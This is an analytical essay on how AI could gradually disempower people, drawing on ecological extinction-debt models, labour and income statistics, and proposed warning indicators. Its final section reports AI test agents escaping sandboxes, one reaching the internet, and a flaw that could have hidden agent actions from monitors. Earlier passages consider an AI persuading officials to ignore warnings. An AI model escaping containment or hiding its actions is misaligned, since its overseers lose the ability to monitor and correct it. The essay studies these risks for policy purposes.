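Governments can tax AI profits and pay the money to citizens, ration electricity so that households come first, and forbid AI agents to own land. If an economy run by AI produced fifty times as much as the world does today, a 2% tax would raise as much as today's entire output. Citizens might still be unable to secure land if others had far more money, but a law reserving farmland for food would work whatever a rival buyer offered.

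Governments might, however, lose their reasons to protect people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need explains much of the spread of public education and voting rights. As Duvenaud says, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits to today's rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and can ignore most of their citizens. Automated forces might also obey an order to fire on a crowd that human soldiers and police could refuse.

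Duvenaud also thinks that free time could turn governments against their citizens. If 30 or 40% of people had no work, and AI helped them organize, they could protest so effectively that the state would collapse unless it restricted them. Such restrictions now have the drawback of keeping people from getting to work, but that would no longer apply to people without jobs. He expects competition between countries to push any party in power the same way, whatever it had promised voters. Citizens might also turn on one another, because if the budget for public payments were fixed, more for one group would mean less for the others. He concedes that this last argument is weaker, since people might persuade the government to pay everyone more.

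Public payments could also make citizens dependent on the state. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the state would then have economic leverage over citizens, who would no longer have any over it. Payments that protected people from the market would leave them more exposed to a change of government.

Governments may not abandon people so readily. Rich countries already support pensioners and others who do not work, although these people vote and have relatives who pay taxes. Millidge expects people to keep political power longer than economic power, and thinks the long growth of the welfare state will probably continue. Zvi doubts that the link between taxes and representation matters much. He thinks ordinary people's influence comes mainly from their ability to strike or rebel, which he expects AI to remove.

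Norway gets part of its income from oil and is still a democracy with generous public services. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes a best case for AI that resembles a richer and more unequal Norway, with the income from AI reaching everyone. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil. Its example suggests that a state can keep serving its citizens if they have already secured strong institutions, and it is less reassuring about countries without them.

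### Resistance before the threshold

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička questions whether people would let such a decline go so far. He examines the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Kasirzadeh, in which lesser harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He objects that both include feedback that worsens the danger but none that limits it. He adds that they include little conflict, so the people in them mostly watch the decline without organizing against it.

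Jedlička describes several processes that could change its course. People act on what they expect, as when customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. People who lose work to AI may form a movement against it, and those who earn their living from it may form another to defend it. Early decisions can be hard to reverse, as when a British law of 1846 settled a dispute between railway companies over track width. Countries with different institutions will adopt AI at different speeds, and the European Union may cope with job losses better than others. As AI enters family life, some people will grow attached to it, and others will resist it as a threat to their freedom.

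He coins the term "social singularity" for the point at which people react to the prospect of very advanced AI strongly enough to redirect its development. This could happen before such AI exists, and might prevent it from being built.

The critique applies most directly to the assumption that AI's share keeps growing until people pass a threshold. If laws or strikes stopped the growth earlier, the loss from crossing the threshold would never become committed. The critique also weakens the assumption that people will not act while harm is still invisible. Unlike plants, people can react to a future shortage. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI, before it had displaced many of them.

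Jedlička's argument doesn't affect the constant-share test, which assumes that nobody intervenes. Some of the processes he describes could also make a committed loss harder to undo, because people who had grown attached to or dependent on AI would defend it. Slower adoption in some countries could create something like the refugia where native plants survive, but these would last only if those countries could withstand competition from countries that adopted AI faster.

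Jedlička's historical cases are better evidence that people resist than that their resistance succeeds. English textile workers destroyed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, but he accepts that the direct effects were often short-lived. He also allows that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. He doesn't estimate how likely any of these outcomes is. Much depends on whether states automate their security forces before most people have a reason to revolt. Kulveit and colleagues think an advanced state might predict unrest and stop it before it had any effect.

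### The work that machines still need from people

For now, AI cannot run without people. Technicians replace failed parts in data centres, crews repair power lines, and miners and factory workers supply the materials for chips and transformers. These workers need food, doctors and schools for their children, so AI also depends on many people outside these industries. An invading grass does not depend on the plants it displaces. If the supply chains that serve people broke down, AI systems would also run short of parts and power and their growth would slow, a feedback that the model of occupied sites does not include.

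This dependence protects some people much better than others. If machines need 1,000 technicians and the 5,000 people who feed, treat and teach them, the machines' owners have a practical reason to keep those 6,000 people alive and well. The owners have no such reason to support anybody else, so most people could become poor long before the last technician lost a job.

The dependence would end if robots could also do the physical work, including mining and construction, and could make and repair both chips and other robots. Part of it could remain if robots lacked even one of these skills. For example, if robots couldn't repair the machines that make chips, the people who did those repairs could stop production by refusing to work.

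Estimates of how long this will take are guesses. Millidge expects the whole transition to last many decades or centuries, depending partly on how much chip and energy shortages and slow infrastructure construction delay AI. Zvi quotes the AI researcher Davidad, who thought an irrecoverable loss of control might be 1 to 5 years away, but put human extinction at 10 to 20 years because robotics is difficult. If Davidad is right, people could permanently lose control while machines still depended on their work. That work would keep them alive for some years but wouldn't let them regain control, perhaps because the workers who could stop the machines were too few or too well paid to try.

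## Which measures of human welfare would fall late

If people lost their livelihoods to AI as slowly as long-lived plants in a meadow die out to foreign grasses, the statistics governments watch most closely would look normal for years. Some would fall late because they count a stock that shrinks slowly, such as savings or the workforce. Others average the people who gain with the people who lose, or include AI's own output, which can grow while people's lives get worse.

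### GDP and the point of no return

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, regardless of who makes or uses it. Suppose people's consumption makes up 80 of a GDP of 100, and spending on new data centres and robots makes up the other 20. If consumption falls by 3% a year while AI spending doubles every two years, GDP grows by about 6% in the first year and keeps growing for as long as these trends last. After ten years, GDP is seven times as large, but people consume 26% less.

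If AI spending starts at 2 instead of 20, GDP falls by about 5% over four years, passes its old level in the seventh year and then rises steeply. So GDP could give a warning if people's consumption began to fall while AI was still a small part of the economy, but the episode would look like a recession followed by a boom.

GDP also leaves out some of what people gain from AI, since a free chatbot adds little to GDP however useful its users find it. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, estimates the consumer surplus from generative AI in the United States, meaning the value people get beyond what they pay, at $172 billion a year.

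GDP might react too late even to a more sudden loss. *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that the point of no return is reasonably likely to come before world GDP starts to grow noticeably faster. More capable AI would cause both events, but through different skills and with different delays, so Kokotajlo saw no reason to expect them at the same time. To speed up the whole economy, AI would have to be cheaper than workers in many jobs. Companies would also have to design and test new products and build factories, often while competing with established firms.

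Gaining political power might take much less. A single AI system that cost a million dollars a day to run would be far too expensive to replace office workers, but it could still be the real power behind a political faction. A system with harmful goals might need only to persuade officials to go on ignoring the few people warning about it. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI to themselves, so it never reached the wider economy.

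Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonization. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. He thinks that by then other societies could do little to change who would dominate the world. Yet world GDP was still on its old trend, and growth did not pick up much until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on the comparison, and says the point of no return could also come years after growth speeds up.

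One objection is that every stand-in for the point of no return is imperfect, and GDP is at least concrete and easy to measure. Kokotajlo replied that he would rather have a vague definition of the right thing than a precise definition of the wrong one, and he agreed with a suggestion that the market value of leading AI companies would be a better guide. Another objection is that growth should speed up before the point of no return, because AI can be useful in far more ways than it can cause one. He replied that faster growth might require AI to automate something like 30% of the tasks people do, and that by then AI might well be able to cause a point of no return in at least one way.

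In a later review attached to the forum version of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo reports that Christiano still expected growth to speed up first. Christiano reasoned that AI products will take much less time to develop than earlier products did, so companies could deploy a new system widely, and speed up the economy, in the months or years before a substantially better one existed. He also objected to the colonial precedent, and Kokotajlo took that objection seriously but kept his view.

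Since then AI has spread quickly without changing economic growth. Worldwide corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025, and about 53% of people used generative AI within three years of its mass release, according to Stanford HAI. But on 1 July 2026 Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* found that American output was growing at near its historical average, with no break in productivity growth. This supports Kokotajlo's narrower point that slow growth is poor evidence that AI is unimportant. It cannot settle his dispute with Christiano, because the point of no return and the faster growth may both still be ahead.

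### Wages, wealth, lives and rights

Average wages can rise when lower-paid workers lose their jobs. Suppose five workers earn $40,000 and five earn $80,000, an average of $60,000. If three of the lower-paid workers lose their jobs, the average for the remaining seven is about $68,600, even though nobody got a raise. The average would start to fall only when AI reduced the pay of people still in work.

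So far, pay has hardly responded to AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used American payroll records to compare jobs in which AI can do much of the work with jobs in which it can do little. Three and a half years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, they found little difference in pay trends between the two groups, even for young workers, whose employment trends had clearly diverged. Employers may be slow to change pay, so the lag for wages could be longer than three and a half years. The records also cover only base salaries, and companies might already have cut bonuses, commissions or share awards. In Korinek and Suh's wage models, by contrast, pay reacts to automation immediately.

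Household wealth lags because it takes time to spend, and because the average combines owners with everyone else. For example, if ten households own $5 million each in shares and ninety have savings of $100,000 each, the average is $590,000. If AI doubles the value of the shares while the ninety lose their wages and spend half their savings, the average rises to $1,045,000, but the median falls from $100,000 to $50,000.

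A household's living standards lag its loss of income by roughly its savings divided by the yearly gap between its spending and its new income. The savings in the earlier example could cover a shortfall of $10,000 a year for twenty years, but savings of $10,000 would cover it for only one. Households with little savings would therefore cut their spending much sooner than average, as butterflies respond to lost grassland sooner than long-lived plants do.

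Population could fall later still, because momentum can keep numbers growing for a generation or more after births drop below replacement. Life expectancy can also lag, because the usual published figure combines this year's death rates at every age and does not follow the people born this year. If a generation that never found steady work began dying prematurely in its sixties, the figure would start to fall about forty years after those people left school. Acute hardship would lower it much sooner, so life expectancy could be a fairly prompt measure of hunger. Russian men lost about six years of life expectancy between 1990 and 1994, as the Soviet economy collapsed.

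Formal legal rights may fall last, because a law stays in force until somebody repeals it. British monarchs still have to approve every new law, but none has refused since 1708, so a count of their formal powers would not show three centuries of decline. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar for citizens, who might keep voting while their votes mattered less and less.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, simulated a government that hands more and more decisions to AI. In the simulation, people permanently lost the ability to challenge those decisions within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards, while elections and budgets continued. These numbers come from the model's assumptions rather than measurements of any real government, but they illustrate how long a legal record could look healthy after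 power had shifted to AI.

Good readings on all these measures would not rule out relative disempowerment, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) warns could be permanent.

### Entry-level hiring as the missing seedlings

Total employment lags because most people already in a profession can keep working after employers stop hiring beginners. Entry-level hiring replenishes a workforce as seedlings replenish a forest of long-lived trees.

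Suppose careers last 45 years, workers are spread evenly across those years, and nobody leaves early. One in 45 retires each year. If employers stop hiring beginners, 78% of the profession is still at work after ten years. The table also shows what happens if employers instead hire 19% fewer beginners each year.

| Years since hiring fell | Still at work, no new entrants | Still at work, 19% fewer entrants |
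|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89% | 98% |
| 10 | 78% | 96% |
| 20 | 56% | 92% |
| 30 | 33% | 87% |
| 45 | 0% | 81% |

With 19% fewer entrants, the profession eventually shrinks by 19%, but only about 4 percentage points of that loss are visible after ten years. The rest follows if hiring stays at the lower level, even if AI advances no further. If employers returned to normal hiring after ten years, the profession would stop shrinking, but the missing cohorts would leave a gap among its experienced workers for decades.

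The 19% matches a measured gap, but in jobs held rather than yearly hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms present in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% after November 2022, while employment in the other three grew by about 10%. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so young people's employment in the two most exposed groups is about 19% below where it would be if it had grown as fast as in the other three.

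Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Total employment at the firms rose by about 6%, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses from AI.

Both findings can be true because the affected group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7% of employment in the sample at the start, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators*, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups. Those workers were 4% of the sample, so a gap of 21 percentage points in their employment growth comes to less than 1% of total employment.

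The gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissing more of them. Young workers' rate of leaving their jobs fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. An ecologist would expect an extinction debt to begin this way, with the adults in place and fewer newcomers. The gap was 15% in data up to July 2025, and Fortune (2026) reported that it was growing by about half a percentage point a month.

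Brynjolfsson and colleagues combined the payroll data with records of how people use the AI model Claude in each occupation. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly had Claude do the task for them. Occupations where users mostly worked alongside it showed no such pattern, and employment of workers over 40 tended to rise there. This is some evidence that AI contributes to the gap, since a general slump in office work would not obviously divide occupations in the same way.

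Other findings also weaken the case. Exposed jobs often require a degree, and adjusting for this cuts the estimated gap between the most and least exposed occupations from 18 percentage points to 9. The adjustment might also remove part of AI's effect if AI is best at what people learn in college. The payroll sample also overrepresents large firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with a margin of error that included zero.

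Exposed jobs had also boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was likely anyway. Employment of young people in these jobs, relative to the least exposed ones, rose by about 13 points up to mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. A return to normal could explain about 13 points of that fall but not the other 17. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the gap but do not claim to have shown that AI caused it. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain.

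Lambert and Schindler (2026) propose remote work as an explanation. When they control for it, the link between AI exposure and employment becomes much weaker. This is plausible, since beginners learn a lot by sitting near experienced colleagues, so a firm whose staff work from home may have less reason to hire them. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues added Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work, the estimated gap shrank only from 18 points to 15. Young people also fell behind in exposed jobs that they cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

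Brynjolfsson and colleagues then followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found that AI exposure predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They suspect the disagreement comes from differences in the data. Lambert and Schindler used job postings and online professional profiles, identifying junior workers by their role, whereas the payroll records give workers' ages. The two explanations may also overlap, because firms that adopted remote work were more likely to adopt AI afterward.

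The unemployment rate counts people without jobs only if they are looking for work, so it would barely rise if less hiring in some jobs led young people to take other jobs or stay in education. Wu's finding of no spike in unemployment among graduates is therefore weaker evidence against a large effect than it seems. Young people's employment in less exposed jobs did grow, but total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample still fell by about 2%, while every older group gained.

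The seedling comparison is also limited because a profession, unlike a tree species, can recruit adults from other fields and retrain them, and young people who miss one career may do well in another. The payroll evidence is therefore good support for a delayed decline in some occupations at large firms, but much weaker support for a delayed decline in people's livelihoods as a whole.

### Indicators that might move first

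A leading indicator would move when people's long-run position changed, rather than when their savings ran out. Kulveit and colleagues propose several. For the economy, they suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest tracking how much popular content AI creates and how much people interact with AI instead of with one another. For politics, they suggest tracking how heavily courts, policymakers and security forces rely on AI, how far democratic processes still influence policy, and how complex laws have become, as a sign of whether people can still understand them.

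Few of these have figures yet. The table lists six indicators that bear directly on whether people could support themselves.

| Indicator | Latest value | Who measures it | How it could raise a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | About 19% below its 1960 peak in American business | US Bureau of Labor Statistics | It began falling decades before AI agents existed |
| Young people's employment in exposed jobs | 19% behind less exposed jobs, June 2026 | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, with ADP | Remote work or a pandemic boom could cause part of the gap |
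| Electricity that people and other industries use | About 98.5% of the world's supply in 2025 | IEA, from data-centre use | People's share can fall while the amount they use rises |
| Capital's share of electronics, through the whole supply chain | Flat or slightly falling, July 2026 | Stanford Digital Economy Lab | Higher profits would raise it without any automation |
| Spending that AI decides on without review | No official figure | Nobody | Much of it could be routine reordering within limits that people set |
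| Essential services that could run without AI | No official figure | Nobody | A service might fail a first test only because staff had not practised |

The first figure comes from *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), which attributes the fall to globalization and automation and later to the rise of a few dominant firms. The Bureau's series covers nonfarm businesses, and its decline is hard to reconcile with the roughly 60% over a century that Kulveit and colleagues cite, so even this indicator's history depends on who measures it. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* also tracks the gap between growth in GDP and growth in personal income, which has widened since 2020. That gap might be an early indicator, because it would open as soon as output stopped reaching people. But American incomes rose and then fell in those years because of pandemic relief payments, which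 could explain some of the widening.

Economists measure capital's share of a product through its whole supply chain by following each dollar of its price until it reaches either a worker or an owner of capital. When someone buys a $1,000 laptop, part of the money pays the workers who assemble it, and part pays the firms that supply the parts, which in turn pay their own workers and suppliers. If the owners' share reached 100%, machines could make laptops, and everything that goes into them, without human work. This would be an early sign that AI no longer depended on people to keep it running. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the highest capital share for any sector is also flat, and lower than it was earlier this century.

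*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a simpler measure of the same kind, the share of AI research spending that goes to computing. A laboratory that spent $600 million on computing and $400 million on staff and everything else would have a share of 60%. Companies already track this spending. But the share could also rise because chips became more expensive, even if AI did no more of the research.

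Spending that AI decides on without human review would rise before poverty did, because control of the economy would shift before people became poor. Measuring it would require a definition of review. A manager who approves 2,000 purchases in an eight-hour shift has about 14 seconds for each, and it would be misleading to count that as human control.

To measure how well a country could run essential services without AI, a hospital, water company or payment network could switch off its AI systems for a day and record how much of its normal service the staff could still provide. That share might fall years before anything went wrong in ordinary use, because skills can fade while the AI is working well. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a RAND report, similarly recommends that organizations assess whether they could restore human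 decision-making.

They also recommend tracking how many people sit in "decisive coalitions", groups whose agreement is enough to settle a matter. On a loan committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a decisive coalition. If AI systems hold two seats, every loan needs at least one person's vote. If they hold three, they can approve loans alone. The number of people on the committee has dropped only from three to two, but they can no longer block a loan, so a headcount would understate the change.

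*Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes a Cultural Human Influence Index, the most developed index to follow from this work. It is a weighted average of four scores, and each country would choose the weights:

- the share of widely consumed culture that people mainly create
- the share of decisions about what to distribute that people make
- how much people interact with one another instead of with AI
- how diverse AI-made and AI-selected culture is, compared with what people produced before

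An average like this can hide the loss it is meant to show. With equal weights and scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.7, the index is 0.6. If people's share of distribution decisions then fell to 0.1 while diversity rose to 0.9, the index would still be 0.6. Publishing the four scores separately would avoid this.

*Who's in Charge* (2026) measured AI's influence on people within individual conversations. Some users treated the AI as an authority, and some seemed to follow complete AI-written scripts for personal decisions that involved their values. Among conversations that users sent as feedback, those with the potential for this kind of disempowerment became more common over time. The causes are uncertain, and people who send feedback may not be typical users.

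*Tracking AI Influence*, a public website, gathers indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable* (2025) proposes that labour agencies measure effects on workers, tax authorities measure public revenue and competition authorities monitor market power. It also recommends that they publish margins of error and differences between industries instead of a single national score. Governments could then respond to whichever measure changed, for example by strengthening competition policy if profits became more concentrated.

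### Checking that an indicator leads

An indicator is a leading one only if it has moved before the outcome in cases where both are known. Horses are one such case. Their purchasing power peaked eight years before their numbers on American farms did, and the low number of young horses in the 1920s preceded most of the later decline. But the price of horses could have fallen for other reasons, and a test also needs cases where an indicator moved and no decline followed.

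The model of occupied sites allows a cleaner test because its outcome is known. Its counterpart to entry-level hiring is the ratio of new livelihoods to failed ones. This ratio is 1 before AI takes any openings. When AI takes a quarter of them, the ratio drops at once to 0.48, while people still hold 52% of all openings. The ratio therefore falls well before the model reaches its outcome.

The ratio then becomes misleading. Failing livelihoods leave openings for newcomers, so the ratio climbs to 0.92 by the time people hold about a fifth of all openings. Anyone who started measuring then would see something close to balance, although the population is heading for extinction. Likewise, a narrower hiring gap in exposed jobs would not prove that those professions had recovered, because their numbers would keep falling until new entrants matched the people leaving.

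The model can also produce a false alarm. If AI takes only 15% of openings, the ratio still falls sharply, to 0.69, but this time it climbs back to 1. People's share of openings settles at 33%, down from 52%, which is a real loss but not the start of a collapse. An observer who sees the ratio fall early cannot tell the two cases apart with any certainty without also knowing the threshold.

Chance can also cause false alarms, and tracking more indicators makes them more likely. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker uses 12 indicators of whether AI is transforming the economy. For each, it simulates the values that would be normal if nothing had changed since 2010. A value above 80% of the simulated ones counts as mild evidence, and one above 95% counts as strong. If nothing had changed, an average of 2.4 of the 12 indicators would still reach one of these levels, including 0.6 that would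 count as strong.

On 1 July 2026, four indicators counted as mild evidence of transformation and two as strong, which is more than chance would usually produce. The two strong ones were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, and both have been rising for a long time. The lab deliberately counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence, so these ratings don't show that generative AI caused any of the changes. Overall, the lab finds no decisive evidence of transformation.

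These risks are a reason to decide in advance what would count as a warning. A statistical agency could publish the indicator level that would trigger one, the outcome it would expect to follow, and the number of years it would allow for that outcome to appear. It could then compare regions where AI has taken a large share of work or electricity with regions where it has not. If living standards later fell only in the regions where the indicator had reached the warning level, there would be some reason to trust it. However, if the outcome takes twenty years to appear, the first proper test will take that long too.

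The quality of human control can be tested over shorter periods. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that many proposed measures don't distinguish uses of AI that give people more power from uses that take it away. If everyone used AI to write their code, for example, some might just be getting more done. The paper suggests interviewing users and testing whether human overseers approve whatever the AI decides. Testers would slip in decisions that an attentive overseer should reject and count how many get through. One reader replied that this would mostly catch the failures testers expect, and would miss overseers who notice a problem but do nothing because they fear legal liability.

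## Whether a committed loss could be reversed in time

A species in extinction debt can recover if enough habitat comes back before its population drops below the Allee threshold. Some of the best empirical evidence comes from rainforest birds, whose recovery took decades even with healthy forest nearby. People might have less time, because competition from AI could weaken the abilities they would need to take resources back.

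### What happened when forest grew back

Ornithologists have netted birds since 1979 in eleven plots of rainforest near Manaus, Brazil, starting before clearing on three large farms isolated the plots. Five of the fragments cover 1 hectare, four cover 10 and two cover 100. Stouffer, Strong and Naka (2009), in *Twenty years of understorey bird extinctions from Amazonian rain forest fragments*, found that species went on disappearing locally for at least 20 years. But the heavy losses suggested by the first few years did not occur, "almost certainly because of recolonization".

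Stouffer, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Understory Bird Communities in Amazonian Rainforest Fragments*, followed the birds to 2007, about 25 years after the clearing. By then the 1-hectare fragments had lost an estimated 44 to 84% of their original species, the 10-hectare fragments 31 to 45%, and the 100-hectare fragments 8 to 16%. Species also arrived between every pair of surveys, and by 2007 arrivals roughly balanced losses. Of the 101 species caught before the clearing, 97 still lived in at least one fragment.

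The forest grew back without any effort to save the birds, because ranchers had abandoned the pasture. By 2007 young forest at least six years old joined every fragment to the unbroken forest 70 to 800 metres away. When people cut the regrowth around a fragment, bird numbers fell again. Places without regrowth did worse. On Barro Colorado Island, a hilltop that the Panama Canal turned into an island, forest birds were still disappearing after 85 years, and about a fifth of the species had gone. An 86-hectare wood in the Javanese city of Bogor lost 60% of its resident forest species.

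Recovery in the Amazon therefore depended on nearby forest that still held the missing species. For people, the equivalent would be a country or industry that had kept its human workers, firms and customers, so that they could spread again from there. Slower adoption of AI in some countries might leave such a source, but none would remain if AI took work, land and energy at the same pace everywhere.

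Recovery can lag behind the return of habitat, as extinction lags behind its loss. Ecologists call the species that a recovering habitat stands to regain a species credit. *Long-term monitoring reveals an avian species credit in secondary forest patches* (Latta, Brouwer and colleagues, 2017) reports evidence of such a credit from ten years of twice-yearly bird surveys in regrowing Costa Rican forest. *Long-term landscape change and bird abundance in Amazonian rainforest fragments* (Stouffer, Bierregaard and colleagues, 2006) reports that some groups of birds had regained their earlier numbers in larger fragments, where 20-year-old regrowth linked them to continuous forest.

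In all these studies, habitat grew back and birds could fly to it. Removing an invading competitor might help plants less. Pulling out foreign grasses frees the ground, but native seeds still have to reach it. In the Californian grasslands that Gilbert and Levine studied, the populations that used to spread seed between the good patches had declined, and they would have to re-establish before seed could move between those patches again.

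Timing can matter as much as the amount of habitat. The deadline in the model of occupied sites comes from *Extinction debt repayment via timely habitat restoration* (Meyer, 2018), which cites a similar result from the ecologist Ilkka Hanski. In Hanski's 2000 model of Finnish forest species, the species survived if a restoration plan began immediately but died out if the same plan began 30 years later. Hanski's result comes from a model, and the Amazon fragments show that real landscapes can turn out better than early predictions.

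Even timely restoration may not undo all the harm. Meyer notes that recovering landscapes do not always regain their former abundance or number of species. Even when they do, the losses during recovery add up to what ecologists call a recovery debt. Similarly, if a town's income fell by a third for ten years and then returned to normal, its people would have lost more than three years of their normal income.

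### What people would need in order to recover

Conservationists who buy land for a declining species keep their money and votes however few of the animals remain. People losing resources to AI would have no such outside rescuer, so they would have to rely on their own shrinking influence. They would have to act before the restoration deadline and before they had too little influence left to reverse the loss.

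To reverse a committed loss in time, people would have to notice it, agree on a response, have the power to move resources, and still have the skills and institutions to use what they got back. Competition from AI could make all of this harder.

A committed loss is hard to notice because the usual measures of welfare fall late. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to come to rely on AI for news and analysis. If that happens, noticing a loss could become harder, because the evidence would reach people through AI systems.

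Agreement on reversing the loss is hard because some people would want to keep the benefits that come with it. Companies that build AI already have reason to resist rules that would cut their profits, and governments want their own countries to lead in AI. Kulveit and colleagues add that some people with close relationships to AI systems are trying to reduce the stigma of such relationships. Their paper cites the tobacco industry as a precedent for delay because it used its wealth for decades to influence laws and attitudes. Many countries eventually tightened smoking rules, so well-funded resistance can fail, but smokers kept dying in the meantime.

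Governments hold most of the power to move resources, and they might need their citizens less as AI takes over work, tax payments and policing. That power could disappear while the laws that grant it remain in force.

Skills could start to fade before AI took any work. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. If a student expects AI to do an accountant's job within ten years, she has little reason to train as one, and a firm has little reason to teach her. Fewer accountants then qualify, which gives firms another reason to automate. Expecting automation could therefore help cause it, even if AI would otherwise have been a poor substitute for accountants.

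Lost skills also take time to replace. If a country handed medical diagnosis to AI for a generation and then reserved it for people again, it would have no one able to do the job and no experienced doctors to train new ones.

In the model of occupied sites, these skills correspond to the colonization rate, which measures how readily existing livelihoods create new ones. The table shows the effect of changing one feature at a time in the example with a deadline of 122 time units, where 25% of the habitat is missing until people restore enough to reduce that to 10%.

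| Change to the example | Restoration deadline (units of time) |
|---|---|
| None | 122 |
| 19% of the habitat was already missing before the loss grew to 25% | 87 |
| The species colonizes 10% less well once the habitat returns | 97 |
| People add populations at time 100, raising occupied sites from 14% to 25% | 187 |

A 10% loss of colonizing ability cuts the deadline by about a fifth, because a larger population must then survive to sustain itself in the returned habitat. With a 15% loss, restoring all but 10% of the habitat would fail at any date, so people would have to return more. The calculation understates the problem because it assumes that colonization weakens only after the habitat returns. If skills faded during the decline, livelihoods would disappear faster too.

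Meyer suggests the strategy in the last row for cases where people cannot restore habitat in time. Adding individuals would not save the species by itself but would delay the deadline. The human equivalent might be public money that kept workers, shops and training courses going while a country decided what to do about AI's share.

Slower responses and an earlier deadline can combine to make a rescue fail. Nobody has estimated how long a real response would take, so the durations here are invented. Suppose people had 20 years to act, and needed 8 to notice the loss, 5 to agree on a response, and 5 to move resources and train workers. They would finish with two years to spare. If competition from AI made every step take a quarter longer, they would need 22.5 years. If fading skills also shortened the deadline by a fifth, to 16 years, they would be 6.5 years late.

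### Stopping growth in 2026

Three attempts in 2026 to restrain AI give some evidence about whether people can stop its growth, although none was a response to the slow loss of livelihoods.

On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of all data centres seeking connection to the state's grid, as Cobler (2026) reported in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*. The grid operator, ERCOT, responded the same day by suspending its first group study of large power users and halting approval of new connections for data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres until ERCOT had finished its review.

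According to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, the queue in August held more than 1,800 projects, about 90% of them data centres. Together they could demand more than 474 gigawatts, while the Texas grid's record peak is a little over 90 gigawatts. Developers will not build most of these projects, and ERCOT excluded 302 gigawatts from its first study, but the projects in its top category alone would use 66 gigawatts.

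The environmental regulator was issuing permits again by 16 November, although ERCOT's full findings were not due until 10 December. One permit went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. Data centres that need the grid must also be connected to it, and the National Law Review found no public sign, as of 28 November, that ERCOT had lifted the pause on connections.

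Enforcing the permit pause was difficult. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, a Texas Tribune story, reports that campaigners found the regulator's system still clearing some construction permits despite the order. The regulator said it suspended those permits, then shut down its electronic filing system and required paper applications. In this small case, people had to bypass an automated process to regain control of it.

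Texas shows that a government can stop new connections within a day when everyone needs the same grid. Democrats and Republicans could also agree, since both opposed local projects over worries about water, pollution and the reliability of the grid. On 3 November, Abbott lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until lawmakers passed stricter rules. Voters had many reasons to choose her, so the result does not measure support for a pause, but the promise did not prevent her from winning.

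OpenAI's pauses were shorter and self-imposed. In August it slowed its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated environment for running software, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. By September it was training such models again, and another one used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI stopped again and resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

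A company can therefore halt its most valuable work at short notice, at least for a few days. It is less clear whether it could stop agents that did not cooperate. During the second pause, OpenAI's test agents found ways to escape their sandboxes and reach the live internet. OpenAI then closed those escape routes. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

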